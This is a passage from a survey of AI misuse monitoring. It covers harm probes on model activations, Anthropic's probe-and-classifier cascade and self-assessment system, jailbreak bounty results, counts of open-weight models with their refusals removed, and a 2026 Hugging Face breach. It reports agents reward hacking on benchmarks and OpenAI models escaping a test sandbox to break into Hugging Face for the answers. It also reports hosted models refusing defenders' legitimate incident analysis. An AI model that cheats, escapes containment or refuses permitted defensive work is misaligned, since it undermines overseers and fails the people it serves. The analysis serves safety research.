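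Both results can be true because the noise-adjusted probe can use a small gap along an axis with little noise, even though that gap barely affects the difference of means. The direction that detects harm best was a poorer target for refusal removal. On the original model, removing it produced a harm score of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for removing the difference of means. On the protected model, removing either direction left the harm score at or below 0.04. Sadeghi and Becker had found a similar difference between detecting and changing truthfulness, and this result extends their finding to refusal in one small model.

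It is less certain that the remaining signal would support a useful harm monitor. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions on topics far from the harmful ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing the topic. Brugere and colleagues found that the noise-adjusted direction already separated the two groups at the original model's first layer, before any processing related to refusal, and they conclude that it tracks the content of the prompt. Balani and Panda's results suggest that such a probe could do much worse on safe prompts that sound dangerous, which this test did not include.

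Training also reduced the monitor's margin for error. The distance between the two groups, measured with the best linear probe, fell from 18.6 standard deviations to 4.7 after the usual 150 steps and 2.7 after 900. If the scores are normally distributed, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 99% of harmful requests at a distance of 4.7 but only 64% at 2.7. The 64% estimate is probably too low, because the measured AUROC after 900 steps was 0.996, and normally distributed scores would give about 0.97. Still, training longer to hide the signal from attackers may also weaken it for monitors.

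The effect on monitors could depend on the type of decoy. *Bait-and-Recover* deliberately distorts the activations in many middle and late layers, so a host would have to check that any probe that reads them still works. Muhamed and colleagues' decoys make harmful prompts stand out more, which might help a probe trained on the protected model.

### Retraining as a separate threat

INSEP's main tests leave out attackers who retrain the weights. On the small Llama model, 100 steps of training on harmful examples produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. All seven defenses ended within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four did slightly worse than it. Brugere and colleagues excluded retraining because it didn't distinguish one defense from another. That is reasonable for ranking defenses, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still has to consider an attack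 that defeats all seven.

ART has the same gap. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retraining still succeeded about 77% of the time. Combining ART with a defense designed to resist retraining lowered that rate to 43%, but refusal removal still succeeded 67% of the time. Kuo and colleagues argue that such defenses will remain vulnerable as long as the model keeps the harmful knowledge and merely refuses to share it.

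## Monitoring records from hosted models

Anthropic has published detailed figures for a system in which a probe scores every exchange with a live Claude model. Over a month of traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, and paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. These figures show that probes make constant monitoring affordable, but they are little help in estimating how much misuse gets through, because a provider can't count the harmful exchanges that all its monitors miss.

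### How Anthropic arrived at a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. The original system used one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers. Testers got past it by exploiting this separation, since some harmful answers look innocent when read without the request.

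These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This is the same kind of obfuscation tax that Bailey and colleagues measured. Because the loss varied so much between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find others that reduced capability less.

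The team first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, a language model that reads the request and the answer together as the answer appears. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation. The team then put a language model about a third of the size in front of it, which passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The small model still had to read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small model as the first screen.

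All of these systems are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so their results are not evidence about monitoring for fraud or cyberattacks.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

At each token, the probe joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one long vector and scores it as any other linear probe would.

On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, a probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Probes on fewer layers did worse.

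To stop a harmful answer midway, a provider needs a score at every token, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless introduction to chemistry, and one goes on to discuss nerve agents. An ordinary loss would count the introduction as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, pushing the probe toward a 50% probability of harm at each of its tokens.

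Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't get an exchange flagged. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4. If eight score 8 and the other eight score −2, it is 3. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

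They also weight each token's share of the loss by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

loss = Σ w_t ℓ_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score, ℓ_t is the usual logistic regression penalty at that token, and τ controls how sharply the weights favor the highest scores. The team set τ to 1.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −2, −1 and 3. The weights are then about 0.007, 0.018 and 0.976. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.08, because the high final score gets nearly all the weight and the low scores at the opening add little. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.98. This large penalty suits streaming, where one confident false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. An equally weighted average would give a loss of 1.16 in both cases.

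The probe can't reduce its loss by giving everything a low score, because it must give at least some part of a harmful exchange a high score. If it scored the whole exchange at −2, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 2.13.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the team's training exchanges did not improve it.

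### What the probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two operations per weight:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Because this probe reads all the layers, it needs 46 times as much computation as one that reads a single layer, but this is still negligible compared with running the model. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

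Nearly all the computation in the finished system therefore comes from the second stage. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Only part of this reduction comes from the probe, because a newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut computation by a factor of three. Most of the remaining reduction comes from running that classifier on a small share of the traffic.

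### Why the errors complement each other

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the cutoff for refusal is 0. An attack that scores 3 on the probe and −1 on the classifier has a final score of 1.2, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have let it pass. A toxicologist's question that scores 1.5 on the probe and −3 on the classifier has a final score of about −0.5, so the system answers it.

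Averaging helps most when the two monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor's scores follow bell curves, harmful exchanges score on average 5 standard deviations higher than benign ones, and the threshold flags 0.1% of benign exchanges. Either monitor alone misses 2.8% of harmful exchanges. Averaging their scores reduces this to 2.1% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.4% if the correlation is 0.5.

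Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier ranked the collected attack exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because a classifier has to infer the meaning from the text, while the probe uses the protected model's internal representation of it. That should help against disguised requests, as it did in the cipher tests by He and colleagues. The classifier can correct the probe on harmless science, where the probe raised more false alarms.

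The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two classifiers combined. The team chose the weights for this comparison on the same data it used for the reported results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. This probably made little difference here, because equal weights did almost as well.

### Results on live traffic and against paid attackers

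From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges in the background. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the combined score marked 0.05% for refusal.

Anthropic also offered testers up to $35,000 for finding a way to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. It classed a vulnerability as high-risk when one approach worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares the finished system with its predecessors.

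| System | Computation, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

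The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain. If the attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the measured rates of all three earlier systems. But the attempts weren't really independent. The testers made one every 32 seconds on average over an estimated 1,736 hours, so many were probably small variations on others.

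The refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for its original classifiers, but slightly above the rates of the two systems that came just before this one.

The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the program found an approach that worked on all eight questions. But a bounty program doesn't attract every kind of attacker. Expert testers outside the program did find such approaches for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the software around the classifiers sometimes let attacks through, however good the classifiers were.

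### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals could be mistakes. If 10 of every million exchanges are harmful and the system refuses 500, at least 490 of those refusals are wrong and at most 2% are correct. The probe would first have sent 55,000 of the million exchanges to the classifier.

Users may tolerate 490 mistaken refusals in a million. But 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, so a provider needs more evidence before it closes an account or punishes anyone in another way.

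A provider also can't work out from the refusal rate how many attacks its system is catching. The same 500 flags could include ten harmful exchanges or none. If 1,000 in a million exchanges were harmful, all 500 flags could be correct and the system would still miss half the misuse. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish how many of the live flags were correct.

Google has disclosed less about its live monitoring of Gemini. In testing, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, a live version would flag 7,000 in every million, so it would need a second stage before Google could act on its flags.

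### Self-assessment, a rival cheap method

Anthropic also monitors conversations through self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues introduced in October in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

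Like a probe, self-assessment saves computation by reusing work the model has already done. The model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese account of the system, reports that it adds under 2% to the model's computation. The probe-based system may add even less. If the original classifiers added 23%, as Anthropic reported in 2025, a system that uses 3.5% as much computation as they did would add about 0.8%.

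On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. The stronger classifier is another language model working from instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with that model and isn't lowered by misuse that both miss.

Self-assessment has advantages over a linear probe. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training examples, detection of the missing category hardly fell. An administrator can also explain exceptions in words, which isn't possible with a linear probe. If a note says that a security test is authorized, Claude will allow work on the listed targets but still flag attacks on others.

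Detection also improved with model size. Among four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. The 96% presumably comes from a different test or model than the 78% for Fable 5, so the figures don't conflict.

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt clever enough to get the model to cooperate may also mislead it when it reviews the conversation. A small outside classifier understands less, but the attacker hasn't been talking to it. Anthropic's tests give this objection some support. According to 凤凰网, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54% when the company used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. The outlet attributes the small drop to attackers noticing each block and trying again, which would also weaken other monitors whose blocks attackers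 can see.

A probe isn't fully independent either, because it reads the same model, but it doesn't rely on the model to report anything. Several of the laboratory studies found harm signals in models that were complying with harmful requests. A probe could detect those signals even if the model's own review classified the conversation as harmless. Running both the probe and the review would show how often their results differ, but Anthropic has not published that comparison.

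### From flags to accounts

Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly to find customers who misuse the model repeatedly. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organization each night, out of users' sight, and refers any organization with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team.

Grouping flags by organization makes a 1% false positive rate usable. Suppose the safety team reviews any organization with at least five flags in 100 conversations. If every conversation is harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of a review is about 0.3%. If 20 of the conversations are harmful and the monitor catches 78% of those, a review is almost certain. An organization with one harmful conversation has only about a 1.5% chance of a review, so this rule is weak against someone who needs a single answer. Priority scores help in that case, since a very serious flag could justify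 a review by itself.

The method has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. One customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, the flags led to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases are good evidence that self-assessment adds to the other monitors, and evidence that large-scale misuse had been getting past them.

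Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request could look harmless by itself. For customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep, older safeguards screened requests one at a time, so in November 2026 the company began testing a system that looks for patterns across requests.

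Under the new arrangement, the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and the provider can read them only through automated systems. The customer's security team receives the alerts. This works well for a company worried about a rogue employee or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but it is less clear how it would work if the company itself were the attacker.

Closing an account is the strongest response, but providers have milder ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes giving the model extra instructions when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which is less able to help with dangerous work.

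When a provider sends flagged requests to a weaker model, false positives do less harm, so the provider can choose a stricter threshold. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, knowing that it would block more harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports, for example, that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

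Anthropic also tried hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can test it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, saying users should know which safeguards apply to them. Hidden verdicts give attackers no feedback, but they also prevent innocent users from noticing and disputing mistakes.

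### Probe monitors for sale

Companies without a research team may be able to buy this kind of monitoring. The interpretability company Goodfire sells a platform called Silico and publishes research on monitors built from probes. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to score well on its task. Goodfire found cheating in 50–96% of runs by three capable open-weight models on three common benchmarks.

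Goodfire found the signal by taking a difference of means over simple synthetic coding examples. It reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cheating that language models reading the agents' written reasoning miss. It also argues that having a second language model judge every run would be too slow and expensive. Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 4.8 million transcripts even if all were harmless.

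Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The results also concern misconduct by the model, so a customer couldn't assume that the same probes would detect a user asking for help with a weapon. An agent that cheats isn't trying to satisfy a human attacker who can keep changing the request.

### Tests by outsiders

Most outside testing of Anthropic's classifiers has been by arrangement with the company. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government institutes in the United States and Britain tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and found weaknesses that the company then addressed. Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes and the research organization FAR.AI for testing versions of the newer system, but they don't report those testers' results separately, so the published success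 rates come from Anthropic's own program.

Anthropic continued testing its biological weapons classifiers through bounties between April 20 and September 11, 2026. It also built an automated attacker and compared it with the human testers on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Automated testing could let a provider check each update quickly, which matters because the probe's threshold can shift whenever the model changes. Human testers are still useful for finding approaches that nobody thought to automate.

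Independent researchers can more easily test monitors that anyone can buy. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* introduces BELLS, a benchmark that varies how harmful a request is and how heavily the user has disguised it. The specialized monitoring products tested on it performed poorly. The result doesn't carry over to the private monitors at Anthropic or Google, which may be much better, but it is a reason not to take a vendor's figures on trust.

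### Misuse that no monitor catches

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company chose the most notable cases it had found and says they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

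Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, involved Anthropic's most capable models. Stronger safeguards could explain this, but Fable 5 was also new in June 2026, which left little time for anyone to misuse it or detect the misuse. Attackers using the newer models could also have been better at staying hidden.

Having people read a random sample of unflagged exchanges is a poor way for a provider to find missed cases, because serious misuse is so rare. If reviewers read 10,000 exchanges and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 300 in a million, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 10 in a million, the rate in the earlier example, they would have to read about 300,000 exchanges and find nothing harmful.

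Comparing two monitors can give a rough estimate of how many harmful accounts go undetected, with less reading. Suppose one monitor finds 50 harmful accounts, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second monitor found 20 of the first one's 50, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all harmful accounts, there are 100 in total, including 30 that neither monitor found. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if the same accounts are hard for both monitors to detect, which is likely when both depend on the same model. A probe and an outside classifier would give a better estimate than two classifiers because their errors overlap less.

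Monitoring records also omit any traffic that wasn't monitored. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one such gap. A contractor is probably much less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous customer is, but a refusal rate measured on other traffic gives no information about those chats.

Even if misuse truly fell, it would be hard to show that probes were the cause. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring alongside filtering of training data, safety training, access control and testing before release, and a provider may use all of these at once. Providers could isolate a probe's effect by switching it on for some traffic and leaving it in shadow mode for the rest. But an attacker who gives up on a hosted service can move to an open-weight model, and any harm done there would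 not appear in the provider's records.

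## Surveys of open-weight models with refusals removed

People who can't get help from a monitored service can download a model that no longer refuses. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosts thousands of them. Published counts range from about 6,000 to 12,000 because researchers counted different things and often included compressed copies of the same models. Their use is much harder to measure, since nobody monitors models running on users' own computers.

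### Four counts of different things

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 terms suggesting that someone had weakened a model's safeguards. By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, the pages where people share a model's files. One of the terms was "roleplay", which can also describe a model with its refusals intact.

A keyword search misses models with uninformative descriptions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to find these by mapping how models and datasets derive from one another. For example, if a developer says nothing about safeguards but lists a dataset of harmful text used in training, that suggests the model is uncensored. On models whose status was known, the paper's classifier was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. It identified 11,598 uncensored models as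 of July 2025.

The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) gives a figure only for models whose weights were edited to stop them from refusing. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of these, up from about 600 in 2024. The newest count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), in which a language model sorted 17,727 search results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The team did not check the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

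| Count | Data up to | Total | Compressed copies | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | About 75% | Any model without working safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | About half | A matching term in the name, tags or description |
| WYSU (NPR) | 2026 | Over 6,000 | Not stated | Refusals removed by editing the weights |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 66% | Safeguards deliberately removed, or data for doing so |

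Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. 10a Labs found about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Without compressed copies, its total falls to 3,471 originals, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets, and the total from Lin and colleagues falls to about 2,950. If NPR's figure includes copies at the same rate, it represents roughly 1,800 separate edits.

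A survey's count depends as much on how it defines these models as on whether it includes copies. The most downloaded model on the list from Lin and colleagues is the base version of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that never had safeguards to remove. They found only 548 models that someone had edited to stop refusals, not counting compressed copies.

The number of models edited to remove refusals is growing. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 a month, not counting copies, before a tool that automates the editing appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. The number of programs built on such models began to climb several months before the tool appeared, when ready-made copies became easier to install. People can use these models without editing them, so easier editing mainly increases the supply.

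### Downloads, copies and takedowns

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey made up about 0.4% of the models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download each model. A program that downloads a model every time it starts a new cloud server can add thousands of downloads a year. A single download can represent one person who uses the model every day or a company that serves it to thousands of customers.

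The downloads reported by Lin and colleagues are even harder to interpret. Their average of 15,461 per model implies about 179 million in total, and about 40% of these went to seven general-purpose models from Mistral AI and EleutherAI. People had many reasons unrelated to missing safeguards to download those models.

A small number of accounts supply most of the downloads. Sokhansanj found that the top five accounts had 60.6% and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The abstract gives about 60% as the share of the top 5% of accounts. That can't be right, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone had more than 60%.) 10a Labs found a similar concentration among accounts that compress models, with three producing 52% of the compressed copies.

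When Hugging Face removes an original, the compressed copies remain under other accounts, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to other platforms. Removing the three largest suppliers of copies would have more effect than removing three typical producers, at least until someone else compressed the same models. One of the three has already disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still in circulation.

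### Whether the models comply

Models with labels such as "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Without one poorly safeguarded model that complied with 39%, the unmodified average would be about 14%. Larger modified models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

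Lin and colleagues got similar results for models edited to remove refusals. These models answered 68% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the original models. Both tests measured only willingness to answer, so some of the answers may have been wrong or useless.

### Evidence of misuse

Public code shows what developers build with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues reviewed a smaller collection by hand and classified 14 of 229 programs (6%) as explicitly malicious and most of the others as benign. The two teams defined "malicious" differently, and 10a Labs again relied on a language model's classification without checking it by hand. Many of the programs may have few users, since those found by 10a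 Labs averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Web services are better evidence that people use the models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 services that ran on them, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Sexual role-play between adults is legal in many countries, but one role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had also reportedly offered prompts involving child sexual abuse. A search of three underground forums began with 16,106 listings and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Some of these advertised criminal services, and others explained how to build a cheaper alternative.

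Evidence about violent crime is more limited. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist plots.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 cases in which people got operational help from AI for a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The total covers AI of every kind, not just models with refusals removed. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

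In July 2026 the organization published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism, and about a third gave meaningful assistance. The two models with refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The test allowed only one attempt per request, so persistent users would probably get more help from the models that still refuse than the test found. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open, so the difference between open and closed models was less clear than one might expect.

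### Proposals for developers and hosts

The organization's director doesn't oppose open weights but proposes three changes. First, specialists in particular harms should test models before release and publish the results, scoring willingness to help separately from the usefulness of the help. Second, developers should try to remove their own model's refusals before publishing its weights, and report the results. Third, companies that store or run models should also accept duties, including checking customers who run edited models at scale.

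Most of these surveys measure only whether a model is willing to comply, and measuring the usefulness of its answers separately would fix that weakness. Testing how well refusals resist removal before a model is released is also sensible, but a good result would be hard to trust because developers would be attacking their own safeguards. In earlier tests, hardened models and monitors did much worse when someone else designed a stronger attack. A bad result is more informative. If refusals are easy to remove, the developer should base the release decision on what the model can do without them.

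The proposal for hosts addresses a different problem, because it applies after release and doesn't depend on refusals surviving.

### Side effects of removing refusals

Editing a model so that it stops refusing can also change how it handles harmless tasks. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared edited and unedited versions of two open models, one Gemma and one Qwen. Each version predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks and made each prediction five times, for 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 in total. The unedited models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit.

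| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła registered the prediction in advance and the increase appeared in both rising and falling markets. A second registered prediction, that the edited models would give very low confidence ratings less often, failed because almost no model gave such ratings. The result for uncertainty words is exploratory because Fafuła finalized the word list after the run.

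The experiment shows that an edited model can differ from the original in ways its user wouldn't notice, and that the direction of some changes depends on the model. It doesn't show that every edited model is more optimistic, because the same person edited both models and the experiment covered only one task, in Polish.

These side effects seem to matter little to an attacker who wants information. Both edited models still followed the required format every time, and Qwen's scores for following instructions didn't change. However, weekly stock movements are close to random, so the experiment couldn't reveal a loss of skill. Sokhansanj's test gives a little more evidence about skill. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the unmodified models.

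Getting past a hosted model's safeguards may reduce its capabilities more than removing refusals from an open-weight model does. Two attacks on Claude Opus 4 sharply lowered its score on a science test, and nothing in these surveys suggests that removing refusals does comparable damage, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The side effects of removing refusals could matter more to someone who lets an edited model act on its own, because an agent that is too optimistic might persist with a bad plan. Legitimate users would also have this problem.

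### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team first tried to use leading hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and reconstructed in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

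The company didn't initially name the hosted models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". It isn't clear whether the models declined or a separate monitor stopped them, so the case isn't evidence against probes in particular.

It is good evidence that false positives can burden defenders while they are investigating an attack. An average false positive rate would barely reflect this problem. If one exchange in 10,000 came from such investigations and a provider blocked all of them, its overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

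Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, blame safeguards that judge the content of a request and ignore who is making it. They work for a security company, so they have an interest in the subject, but their diagnosis fits the facts, because the same command can appear in an attack and in the investigation of that attack. They want providers to consider the user's authority and surroundings too, but they accept that a provider can't believe everyone who claims to be authorized. A provider could verify security teams in advance and apply looser thresholds to their accounts, though this would help only teams that had signed up before an attack.

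While OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills with safeguards turned off, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The break-in is not an example of the misuse that the surveys are meant to measure, because the intruder was neither a criminal nor an edited open-weight model.

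The defenders ran GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, without removing its refusals, so the case supports access to open weights more than it supports refusal removal. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

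### Whether a host could monitor an edited model

A company that offers customers a model edited to remove refusals could also run a harm probe on it. The edit doesn't necessarily remove the signal the probe detects, because harm and refusal are largely separate signals in the model.

The host would still need to test the probe on the edited model and reset its threshold. Changes in the accompanying files can also affect the probe. Fafuła found that one edited model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, and had to discard and repeat that run. A similar fault could change the scores of a probe that reads the template's last token.

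A host might not have to develop a probe from scratch for each of the thousands of models. Based on 10a Labs' percentages, four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) account for nearly 80% of the repositories. Each family includes many versions and sizes, but a probe developed for one version could be a starting point for models edited from it.

Monitoring can also preserve the reason for choosing such a model. A host could let customers write violent fiction or study malware without refusals, while using a narrow probe to detect help with biological weapons. False positives would still be a problem for researchers who work on that subject, but they would affect fewer people than broad refusals do.

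Whether anyone can do this depends on who runs the model.

| Who handles the model | What they can see | Could they run a harm monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| A site that stores the files | Uploads and downloads | No, but it can label, restrict or remove files |
| A company that runs the model for customers | Requests, answers and activations | Yes |
| A developer whose app uses that company's service | Requests and answers | Yes, but only one that reads text |
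| A cloud company that rents out machines | Normally only the account and its computer use | Not without inspecting the customer's data |
| A person using their own computer | Everything | Yes, but they can turn it off |

File-sharing sites have made little use of their moderation powers. Lin and colleagues found that, of the models they identified, Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% as unsuitable for some audiences.

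The responsibility for monitoring would therefore fall mainly on companies that run models for others. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models, but the web services found by Lin and colleagues show that hosting such models is more common elsewhere. 10a Labs describes a company that paid a developer to make an uncensored model and sells access to it. Community accounts then published 73 repackaged copies, which the company can't monitor. A business that advertises that its model doesn't refuse requests has little commercial reason to add a monitor, so a law or a contract with its suppliers would probably have to require one.

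Such a duty would cover large models better than small ones. About 41% of the repositories 10a Labs counted contain models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on home computers. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so very few people could run an edited version at home. Most would need to use a hosting company, which could monitor them, or rent machines from an owner who normally couldn't. They could also look for a host in a country that doesn't require monitoring.
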